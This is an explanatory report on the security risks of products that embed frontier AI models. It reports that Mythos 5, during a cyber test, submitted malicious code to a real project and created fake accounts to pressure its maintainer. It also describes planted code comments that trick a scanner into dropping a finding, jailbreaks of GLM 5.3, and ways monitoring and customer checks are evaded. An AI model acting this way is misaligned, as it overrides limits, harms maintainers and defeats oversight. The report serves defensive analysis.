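The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a similar failure in which coding agents using Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran an attacker's program after being asked to test an untrusted software library for security problems. A scanner that can only read files could not have run the program, but a model that can't run code also can't check whether a suspected flaw is real. Vendors that want this check can run it in a sandbox with no secrets and no network connection, which leaves less for an attacker to gain.

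### A planted comment, step by step

A company might accept code from outside contributors and scan it with an embedded model. A contributor could add a file-upload feature with a deliberate flaw. Above the flaw, the contributor could write a comment falsely claiming that another part of the program has already checked each file.

The scanner's model reads the code, detects the missing check, and then reads the comment. If it treats the comment as true, it drops the finding, the company accepts the code, and the contributor knows exactly where the flaw is. The model doesn't have to produce anything forbidden, because the system's only output is a list of findings with one item missing.

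Evron tested a planted comment of this kind on RepoAudit, an open-source scanner, using GPT-6 Astra. The scanner dropped a real vulnerability in one of three runs, and its report did not mention the flaw. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the trick can work on a strong recent model.

The company would have trouble noticing, because a report that misses a flaw looks much like a report on clean code. A scanner can make this easier to catch by listing the findings it dismissed and why. One tool from the security firm Trail of Bits does this. The model may dismiss a finding because of a safety comment, but the tool still records the finding in a separate file so a reviewer can check the comment's claim.

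The contributor might not need to fool the model. Scanners use simple rules to decide which files to send to the model, and those rules can exclude vulnerable files. Evron made a single vulnerable file that six scanners dropped before its code reached their models, five of them without notifying the user. Restricting the model's inputs helps control how customers use it, but an outsider who knows the rules can use them to keep vulnerable code from reaching the model.

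The contributor could instead write a comment asking for an exploit. The model would have to ignore its instructions, write the exploit and fit it into a finding that gets past the filters. Even then, the finding would go to the company. The contributor has no account and would see it only if the company posts its scan results where contributors can read them. Many open-source projects discuss code changes in public, so vendors need to control where findings go as well as what they contain.

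The comment also can't make the model attack the company's servers if the model has no tool that reaches them. At worst, the contributor can make the list wrong by causing the model to omit a finding, lower its rating, or suggest a patch that contains a new mistake. A person who reviews the patch could catch the mistake, but nobody would review the omitted finding.

A dishonest customer has an advantage over the contributor because the customer can both plant the comment and read the results. How much the customer can extract depends on how much each field can hold. A four-level severity rating carries only two bits of information, while a written explanation or a patch can contain a whole exploit. A vendor can limit this extraction by shortening the explanations and testing that each patch changes only the code it is meant to repair.

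### When nobody is steering

The restrictions also have to hold when the model exceeds its task without an attacker prompting it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cyber test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

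## Can a customer turn the product's permitted task against others?

A security product can do its intended job and still help an attacker if the customer gives it someone else's code or network to examine. A thief who stole a company's source code could use a scanner to list its flaws. An intruder inside a hospital's network could use an exposure-management tool to find the best route to the patient records. A malware author could also run new versions of a program past a detector until one went undetected.

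Limits on prompts, tools and output do little to stop customers who use the product's permitted task against others, because the model never does anything outside that task. To stop them, the vendor has to find out who they are and whether they have any right to the code or machines they submit.

### Scanning stolen code

Claude Security, for example, accepts repositories hosted on GitHub or on Git servers that customers run themselves. A thief could upload stolen files to their own server, create a token that can read them, and enter the address and token in the product. The token would prove only that the thief can read the copy they uploaded.

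The thief would also need an account on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, either under a false company name or with a stolen login. Price might not be much of an obstacle. Anthropic charges for the tokens a scan uses, but until the end of December 2026 it gives eligible Enterprise organisations up to $25,000 a month in credits for at most two months, and they don't have to apply.

Other code scanners also require only proof of access. According to CloudDefense's *GitHub Integration Report*, a customer just needs a GitHub account that can access the repositories, whether public or private.

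Vendors could also check who wrote the code. A Git repository usually carries a history of its changes, with the name and email address of each programmer. A scanner could compare those addresses with the customer company's own, and the vendor could question a customer whose code came entirely from another firm's employees. A careful thief would delete the history first. A large program with no history looks suspicious, but honest companies also discard the history when they move code between systems.

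Companies could also register fingerprints of their private code (short values computed from the files) with the vendor, which could then spot the same files under another customer's account. The owner would have to register before the theft, and the vendor would still have to tell a thief from a legitimate contractor.

### Why open source defeats ownership checks

Fingerprints work best on open-source software, because vendors can collect the files themselves. But a match identifies only the code and can't show that the customer intends harm, since open-source licences let anyone copy the files.

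Anthropic's contract ban covers only open-source projects outside the customer's own codebase, which makes it easy to get around. An attacker who wants to find flaws in a popular library could write a ten-line program that uses it, and the library would then be part of the attacker's codebase. Honest companies routinely include libraries in their software, and a flaw in a library can expose them as badly as a flaw in their own code. A scanner that skipped open-source components would miss those flaws. No ownership check can separate the honest company from the attacker, because both have the same right to the same files.

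If the scanner found a flaw in an unmodified open-source file, the vendor could instead tell the project's maintainers first and withhold the details from the customer until a fix was ready. This would protect other users of the library from a malicious customer. But it would also leave an honest customer exposed without knowing why, and send more reports to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

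Maintainers can also scan their own projects before attackers do. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These efforts may leave fewer flaws for a misdirected scan to find, though they don't prevent such a scan. How much an attacker gains from the remaining flaws depends on how much work it takes to turn them into exploits.

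### Mapping a network the user has broken into

Networks are harder to copy than code, so a vendor can at least ask customers to prove that they control the real network. For a website, vendors commonly give the customer a random string to publish on the site or in the domain's records. For computers inside an organisation, the customer usually has to install the vendor's software, which requires administrator rights.

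These tests prove control, and control is what an intruder has gained by breaking in.

| Check | What it proves | How a dishonest customer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Token or app that can read a repository | The customer can read this copy of the code | Upload a stolen copy to their own server |
| Random code published on a website | The customer can change the site | Break into the site first |
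| Vendor's software running on the machines | The customer had administrator rights there | Gain those rights through an attack |
| Identity or business check | The customer's documents match a real person or company | Impersonate a real company, or use a real name and lie about the target |
| Contract term | The customer promised to scan only permitted targets | Break the promise |

An intruder could try to use Tenable's Adversary View on a victim by taking over the victim's Tenable account, or by opening a separate account and planting Tenable's scanning software inside the victim's network. The ownership check would not stop an intruder with a stolen account, because that account belongs to the network's owner.

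EDR research gives some idea of how well the separate account might work. In *EvilEDR*, Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues (2025) built a test network protected by one EDR product, then played an attacker who installs a second one and controls it from outside. They tested each of four products, from Microsoft, Elastic, Sophos and Trend Micro, in both roles. The attacker's product ran undetected every time.

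The attacker's product could collect information about the system, run commands and copy files out. The attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because these are normal EDR functions. The product also looked trustworthy because it carried the vendor's valid digital signature and, when the vendor hosted the control server, its traffic went to the vendor's own internet addresses.

The attacker in this experiment already had administrator rights on the machine, so the EDR product helped with the later stages of an attack but not with getting in. A restricted model would probably also be most useful to an intruder in those later stages, when there is a lot of data about machines and accounts to sort through.

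Confinement does give defenders one advantage, because an attacker using an API-wrapped model has to send the victim's data through the vendor or the lab, and either can close the account. By contrast, an attacker can run some EDR products entirely on their own servers, which leaves the vendor little to observe.

Alachkar and colleagues reported their results to the four vendors in December 2024. By late January, two had replied. One rated the problem low severity, and the other was looking into ways to reduce it.

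### Attackers are already security customers

Criminals have good reasons to want EDR products. They can switch off protection or suppress alerts if they have access to a victim's management console, and they can use a private copy to test malware against the product before an attack.

SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* (April 2025), which covers attacks on the company itself, describes an active market in access to endpoint detection and response (EDR) consoles. Sellers on criminal forums and messaging services offer it for sale or rent. Other criminals find working passwords in data stolen by malware or bribe employees, and some groups offer $20,000 or more for inside help. Leaked messages from the ransomware group Black Basta show its members testing against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before attacks.

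The ransomware group Nitrogen buys licences by posing as a real company, with a lookalike website and email addresses, and approaching small resellers that do little vetting. Front companies have bought attack tools in a similar way. SentinelOne now treats its resellers' identity checks as part of what it has to defend, and scores licence requests on warning signs such as mismatched domain records. It also watches for unusual console logins and can cut off leaked copies of its software.

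Attackers can use free trials as well. In tests described by Cyber Security News, the researchers Mike Manrod and Ezra Woods used Cisco Secure Endpoint to disable both CrowdStrike Falcon and Elastic Defend without setting off alerts. Advania, an IT services company, notes that the method requires local administrator rights, which already give an attacker considerable control over the machine.

Vendors have caught some of these customers because EDR software reports back. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, was investigating an extortion attempt when it found two computers that the victim did not recognise. The attackers had installed old versions of Palo Alto's Cortex XDR on them to test a tool for disabling security software. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas et al., 2025) reports that these machines were connected to the victim's EDR platform, which gave the investigators access. They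 found the tool, videos of it defeating various products, and a business form that helped them identify a man they believe helped develop it. They could not establish that he was behind the extortion attempt.

Huntress, which sells EDR with its own analysts watching the alerts, was similarly lucky in 2025. An attacker researching a rival product clicked on a Huntress advertisement, started a free trial and installed the software on the computer they used for attacks. Huntress's analysts saw malware alerts, then recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents. They removed the software 84 minutes after the attacker installed it.

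By then Huntress had seen about three months of the attacker's work in the browser history, including research on banks and software companies. It traced the attacker's servers and found signs of access to more than 2,400 accounts over two weeks.

These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because vendors can only write about the attackers they notice. The Huntress customer, for example, reused a known machine. A code scanner also collects much less evidence about its users than an EDR product does. An EDR vendor may see a customer's programs and browser history, while a scanner's vendor may see only an account and some source code.

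This visibility also makes honest customers uneasy. Techzine reported that some security specialists objected to how closely Huntress could watch a customer, malicious or not. Others defended the monitoring because the user had chosen to install the software and the malware alerts gave Huntress a reason to investigate.

### Testing malware until it passes

Criminal services now offer what SentinelOne calls "EDR Testing-as-a-Service". A customer submits malware, and the service runs it against several EDR products in a semi-private environment where the vendors are less likely to notice. The customer then changes the malware and tries again.

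This method can defeat even a very good detector. Suppose the detector catches 99% of the versions a malware author produces, and the results are independent. After 100 versions, the author has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. After 300, the chance is about 95%. A detector that explains each alert would speed up the search, because the author could use the explanation to decide what to change.

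An AI detector may give different answers on the same file, so malware that passed once by luck would probably be caught on the victim's computer. The malware author would have to submit the file several more times to learn whether it reliably evades detection, and each submission would leave another record.

Malware testing is easier to notice than a scan of stolen code because the malware author sends a long series of nearly identical files. The thief may need only one scan, which looks like any other. A vendor could look for such series, slow its answers to new accounts, or leave explanations out of alerts until it knows the customer better. A testing service could respond by spreading its submissions over many accounts.

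Vendors would need to solve this problem before letting a restricted model decide what an EDR product blocks. CrowdStrike offers a free trial of Falcon "in just a few clicks". If it extends GPT-5.6 Cyber across Falcon as planned, it will have to decide whether trial customers get the model too.

### The lab relies on the vendor's checks

When an outside vendor embeds a model, the lab vets the vendor and the vendor vets the customer. If the vendor sells through resellers, the person who meets the customer may work for a third company, which is the kind of gap Nitrogen looks for.

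By default, the lab may see only requests from the vendor's account. Suppose 500 customers use a scanner and one of them submits 20 stolen repositories over a month. The lab would have little reason to connect those scans, because they would be mixed in with everyone else's work.

Anthropic lets a vendor create a record for each customer and attach the record's identifier to that customer's requests, according to its *User Profiles*. The record can include the customer's country, account status and a scrambled form of their email address. Anthropic distinguishes people who use a vendor's product from companies to which the vendor resells access to Claude.

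With these labels, the lab could group the 20 scans and ask the vendor about that customer without cutting off the other 499. But Anthropic does not verify the details that vendors enter, and vendors can leave them blank. If Nitrogen fooled the vendor, the lab would receive the fake company's details.

Anthropic can check some customers itself. A vendor can send its customer a link to Anthropic's verification portal, and the customer's record can show whether Anthropic has granted, refused or not yet decided on a particular form of trust. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks on people and businesses through an outside company, Persona, for some uses of Anthropic's own services. Direct checks make impersonation harder, but a real company can pass them and still submit code it stole.

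For a product that runs Mythos through an outside vendor, the parties see roughly this:

| Party | What it can see | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The customer's account and data, the model's raw replies and the artifacts | Whether the customer has a right to the target |
| Anthropic | The vendor's requests and the model's replies, when the vendor uses Anthropic's own API, plus any customer label | Who the customer really is, and what they do with the artifact |
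| Customer | The artifact | The vendor's instructions and the model's raw replies |
| Owner of the code or network | Nothing, unless someone warns them | That anyone ran the scan |

With Claude Security, Anthropic can link the account to the traffic directly, but it has no routine contact with the owner of a stolen repository, who is best placed to object.

### What monitoring can catch

Anthropic retains Mythos-class traffic for 30 days to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping one gets past the model's refusals. A malware author testing new versions would leave a similar pattern.

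Automated systems scan the retained traffic, which Anthropic's staff cannot read by default. If the systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged traffic after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

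Where retained data is stored depends on how the vendor accesses the model. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, it stays in the cloud provider's environment. An attacker who used one product hosted on Amazon and another hosted on Google would leave traces in both environments, and the traces in each might not look alarming on their own.

Monitoring is also one of the few defences against stolen accounts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, quotes Anthropic as saying it had seen misuse involving enterprise customers' stolen credentials, which it found hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A thief who takes over a Claude Security account may not need to run a scan, because they could read the findings already there. This may not produce any new model traffic, so the vendor would also have to monitor logins and downloads.

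This monitoring reduces honest customers' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned that the 30-day rule overrode agreements in which Anthropic had promised to store nothing. It also warned that a software supplier could switch to the publicly available Fable 5 overnight, before its customers had assessed the risk. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the rule, and Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models.

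As a partial concession, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. The system keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls and lets the customer decide who reviews flagged activity. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* does not extend that temporary option to Mythos, and Anthropic's real-time filters and usage rules still apply. OpenAI had announced a system in August that is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts or replies.

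Customer-held records work well when the customer is honest and worried about outsiders, but badly when the customer is the one misusing the model. In an embedded product, Anthropic's direct customer is the vendor, so a vendor using such a system would hold the records about its own customers. An abusive customer of the vendor could not tamper with those records, but Anthropic would depend even more on the vendor to notice and report the abuse.

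Even under the 30-day rule, the records may not last long enough. A thief could scan stolen code in January and attack in March. If nothing had flagged the scan, Anthropic would normally have deleted the traffic before the victim had any reason to ask about it.

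## Does a reported flaw or a patch give an attacker the exploit?

Anthropic's example of a low-risk product is a repair tool that returns only a list of patches. A patch shows where the flaw was and often what kind of input triggers it. With help from an AI model, someone who has the patch can sometimes build an exploit within hours.

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them, a technique called "patch diffing". A security update may change only a few lines out of millions, and those lines mark where the error was.

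A patch often adds a check that the old version lacked. Suppose a program takes a number from the user, adds 2 and reserves that many bytes of memory. If it stores the number in 32 bits, the largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295, so adding 2 to 4,294,967,294 wraps around to 0. The program reserves no memory, then writes its data over something else. The patch adds a test that the result is larger than the original number. An attacker who reads the patch knows to send the old version a number that fails this test.

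In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated this reasoning. Their software found the checks a patch had added and calculated an input that would fail one of them. They then ran the unpatched program on that input to see whether it misbehaved. They got an exploit for each of the five Microsoft programs they tried.

| Program | What the exploit did | Total time |
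|---|---|---|
| ASPNet_Filter, part of Microsoft's web server | Read files in protected folders | 28 seconds |
| GDI, which draws graphics | Crashed the program, or took control after repeated tries | 119 seconds |
| PNG image reader | Crashed the program, or took control after repeated tries | 131 seconds |
| IGMP, a network service | Froze the whole machine | 186 seconds |
| DSA_SetItem, which web pages could reach | Crashed the browser, or took control after repeated tries | 378 seconds |

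Comparing the two versions took most of the time for every program except the PNG reader. The researchers knew of no published exploit for three of the five flaws.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated, because building a fully working exploit takes many steps and the software automated only one, in certain cases. The paper does define an exploit as any input that makes a program break a safety rule, which includes inputs that only cause a crash, and its method works only when the patch adds a missing check. But the researchers reported taking control through three of the five flaws, so the objection is stronger against the paper's general claim than against these results.

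### What AI models can do with a patch

Language models can also exploit flaws other than missing checks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly disclosed flaws. GPT-3.5, the open-source models tested and commercial scanners exploited none.

Newer systems do this kind of work for a few dollars. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested AI agents on flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. At the higher of two reasoning settings, the agent reproduced 56 flaws, averaging 12 minutes and $2.49 per success. At the lower setting, it reproduced 47, averaging 19 minutes and $2.57. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) tested VulnSage, a system that starts from alerts about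 vulnerabilities in Java and JavaScript code. Including failures, each alert took about eight minutes and cost about $0.97 at the price of a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Success rates based on public vulnerability records can be misleading. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) notes that security advisories often include a proof of concept or the steps of an attack. In those cases, a model may only have to get someone else's exploit running.

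Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test at Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They gave each model the changed source code for 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, but withheld the advisories and the tests that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had written for the flaws. For 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the models had Microsoft's short advisories but no source code, so they had to work from compiled programs. Each model got three tries at each flaw, with its safeguards off.

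| Result | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview triggered the flaw | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview built a working exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 triggered the flaw | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 built a working exploit | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. They let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need some access to it. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine without the full browser's other protections, so they would not have been enough to take over a visitor's computer.

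*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an October test on the full Firefox browser by Epoch AI, a research group. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped. It built web pages that stole a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12.

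The $1,000 excludes most of the more than $100,000 that Epoch spent on the Firefox work, which included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The published fixes also weren't enough to attack the most recent versions, for which GLM 5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw that Mozilla repaired in Firefox 159. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending, although Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

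GLM 5.3 never refused Epoch's requests, which the researchers framed as a security exercise. By contrast, *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) lists refusals among the main limits on producing exploits with leading models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

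An attacker can therefore divide the work between two models. A product running Mythos finds the flaw and returns a patch, as designed. The attacker then gives the patch to an open-weight model and asks for the exploit. The product's filters would process only an ordinary repair.

### Attackers already do this

In November 2026 Google's threat researchers reported the first case they had seen of attackers using a program to turn patches into exploits with no person involved. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the program, exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. The program compared popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, drafted an exploit for any likely flaw, and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from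 simpler attacks.

In late August, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's software for managing office printers before the public knew about them. Within a day of disclosure, Huntress and other researchers had used language models to build working exploits.

Four days after disclosure, an attacker used AI agents to do the same. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reports that the operator began by collecting PaperCut's advisories and release information. The agents broke into a victim's server less than four hours after starting work on the exploit, according to SC Media, and the campaign compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 named organisations. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an investment firm's newsletter, add that half of the organisations were schools and that the attacker used a cheap open-weight model.

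The exploit did not guarantee the attacker much more than a foothold. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those named. GreyNoise, the security company that investigated the campaign, concluded that ordinary hardening helps even against attacks run by AI agents.

### Which artifacts give away the most

Security products return several kinds of output, some of which save an attacker much more work than others. The table lists them from least to most revealing.

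| Artifact | What an attacker learns | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that the product blocked something | The product recognises this attack | Find an attack that it doesn't recognise |
| Severity score | The program has a flaw, and roughly how bad it is | Find the flaw |
| Description with location | Where the flaw is and what kind it is | Work out how to trigger it and build an exploit |
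| Patch | Exactly which code was wrong and how the fix changes it | Work out an input that triggers it and build an exploit |
| Proof of concept | An input that triggers the flaw | Turn the crash into control, if the flaw allows it |
| Full attack path through a named network | Which weaknesses to use, and in what order, to reach something valuable | Carry out the steps on that network |

The order is only approximate. A long description, such as those in Claude Security's findings, can reveal more than a patch. An attack path, such as the ranked chains Tenable's customers receive, is very useful against one organisation but nearly useless against others, while a proof of concept for a popular program works against everyone who runs the vulnerable version.

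How much work a proof of concept saves an attacker also depends on the attacker's model. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview turned 8 of its 14 crashes into working exploits, while Opus 4.8 turned 2 of 11. An attacker with the weaker model would more often fail to turn a crash into an exploit.

AI has made less revealing reports and patches more dangerous, because a model can search quickly once it knows roughly where to look. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains an open-source web library called cohttp, tested this in August after receiving a private report of a flaw. He told his AI agent only to look at how the library handled file paths. KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026) reports that the agent found several related problems and built a working exploit in under a minute.

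Madhavapeddy then published a proposed fix for other programmers to review. About ten minutes later, someone was probing his web server for the same kind of flaw. Automated scanners constantly look for this common type of flaw, so the timing may be a coincidence. The experiment with his own agent is better evidence, and it suggests that a product can reveal a flaw by returning just a category and a file name, at least when the attacker can read the code.

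Severity scores are less useful to attackers than they look. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. An attacker who skipped the low-rated flaws would have missed some that the model could trigger, and a defender who put off patching them would have stayed exposed.

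### Private code and shared software

Suppose a bank scans a payroll program that its staff wrote and that runs only on its own servers. The scanner finds a flaw and suggests a patch. An attacker who obtained the patch would still need a way to reach the bank's server, and would have no other targets because nobody else runs the program. Once the bank installs the patch, it is almost worthless to an attacker. Anthropic's claim that a patch is a low-risk output is convincing in this case, but less so when a customer scans code it doesn't own.

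Now suppose the flaw is in an open-source library used by the payroll program and by 50,000 other companies. The bank can repair its own copy in an afternoon, but the other companies are still vulnerable and don't know it. To a dishonest programmer at the bank, or an intruder who reads the scan results, the finding is more valuable than an n-day because it is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so nobody else can install a fix.

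Many customers may scan the same library. If 500 of them receive the same finding, one careless or malicious recipient can expose all the others. The vendor may not realise that it has told 500 organisations about an unpublished flaw, because each finding appears to concern only the customer that receives it.

A finding that repeats public information adds much less risk. If the library's maintainers have already published a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions themselves. The scanner's finding helps the bank see that it needs the update, but gives attackers no new information about the flaw.

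### How many machines are still exposed

Once a patch for shared software is public, the danger depends on whether attackers finish the exploit before users install the update. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet.

If every device installs the patch as soon as it is offered, and the unpatched share shrinks by the same proportion each day, the share still exposed after *t* days is 0.1^(*t*/7). Half of the remaining devices then update every 2.1 days.

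| Time until the exploit is ready | Devices still exposed | In a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 85% | 8,500 |
| 1 day | 72% | 7,200 |
| 2 days | 52% | 5,200 |
| 7 days | 10% | 1,000 |
| 14 days | 1% | 100 |

In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. If it had taken 12 hours and defenders had patched at the same speed, about 85 times as many devices would have been exposed.

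The real exposed share is probably higher in the first few days, because a device may not install a patch as soon as it is offered, and Autopatch doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any device on this schedule received the patch, which makes the exposed share 100%.

The formula also underestimates how many devices remain unpatched weeks after a patch is released. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Under the formula, only about four devices in a billion would still have been unpatched by then. WannaCry nevertheless infected many devices, because many organisations update far more slowly than a well-run Autopatch fleet. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period or for their manufacturer to approve the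 fix.

Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in its source code before it ships the new version, and the median wait for the patches in Anthropic's test was 19 days. During that time, all users are exposed, even those who install updates promptly, because there is no update to install.

### Is it still better to publish the fix?

Disclosing a flaw has always risked helping attackers. According to Errata Security, people who found flaws once published all the details, often with a proof of concept, which angered many users because attackers struck before the users could patch. But keeping a flaw secret leaves everyone vulnerable for as long as it exists, and attackers may already know about it, as they did with the PaperCut flaw.

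The case for fixing a flaw now is strongest when attackers would soon have found it themselves. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, publishing a fix permanently protects those who install it but puts slow updaters in danger much earlier. As more attackers get capable models, old flaws become less likely to stay hidden, which strengthens the case for fixing them now. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had similar models. Those discoveries protect users only after they install the fixes, and each published fix also gives attackers a starting point for an exploit.

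Developers often publish a fix but delay explaining it as a precaution. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, with no details of the flaw, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). GLM 5.3 still identified them by reading the code. Keeping the source code secret doesn't prevent this either, since Mythos Preview could work from compiled Windows programs. Delaying the details may still slow down attackers with weaker models, but it can't be the main defence.

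Coordinated release keeps the fix private for longer. The finder tells the maintainers, they prepare an update under an agreed period of secrecy called an embargo, and everyone publishes on the same day. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then getting them to users faster. They also advise against fixing several flaws in one update if an attacker could combine those flaws, although separate fixes mean more updates for users to install.

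Embargoes suit companies better than open-source projects, which often develop fixes in public. Anyone could read Madhavapeddy's fix for two weeks before he released the new version. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who doubts that existing embargo practices can still work when a rumour is enough for an AI agent to find the flaw. When word of two serious flaws in the web language PHP leaked early, exploit attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix, according to Ezra and Zhang.

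Security vendors could build some of these precautions into their products. A scanner could check whether a fix for a flaw in shared code is already public. If it isn't, and the vendor tells the maintainers first, the scanner could still offer the customer a temporary protection, such as turning off the affected feature. Even that would show a capable attacker which feature to examine, so the maintainers would need to fix the flaw quickly.

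## Can the model's skill be copied from the product's outputs?

A customer who saved enough findings and patches could use them to train their own model. That model could work on code nobody has scanned yet, whereas an exploit built from a patch works against only one flaw. It would also run on the customer's own machines, where the vendor couldn't monitor its use.

Copying a model's skill from its outputs is called distillation. The copier sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the question-answer pairs until it gives similar answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model usually breaks that company's terms, so copiers tend to hide who they are.

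The number of answers a copier needs depends on what they want to copy. Copying the model's parameters, or weights, would reproduce the model itself. Copying its general ability would produce a rival model that is good at most of the same things, and the largest known attempts have used millions of answers. Copying one narrow skill, such as spotting flaws in C code, may take only thousands.

### Recovering the parameters

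Early attacks recovered simple models almost exactly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked prediction services run by Amazon and BigML. These services returned a confidence score with each prediction, such as an 83% chance that a borrower would repay a loan. In logistic regression, a common kind of model, the score *p* obeys

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

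where the *x*s are the facts about the borrower and the *w*s and *b* are the secret parameters. Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. The researchers used a different method for decision trees, which they mapped branch by branch. Their attacks on the live services took between 650 and about 4,000 queries.

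The researchers found that an attacker could still train a rougher copy of the model from the predicted categories alone, even when the scores were withheld as a defense.

Large language models are much harder to copy this way. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. This cost under $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, and the researchers estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on token scores and "logit bias", a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Their suggested fixes included removing that setting, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, and redesigning the final layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

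A customer who receives a patch sees no token scores and has no such setting to adjust, so these attacks do not work. Anyone who wants the parameters of a model like Mythos would have to steal the weights.

### Copying general ability

Companies that want to build a rival model have distilled existing ones on a very large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter that June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

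| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for training other models |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

The labs bought access from proxy services that resell Claude through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' copying requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

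Other labs have reported similar attempts. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, mentions a case involving 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini model. In September, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese distillation named six firms and put the total at billions of tokens. One of the six firms was Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 model built the Firefox exploits in Epoch's test.

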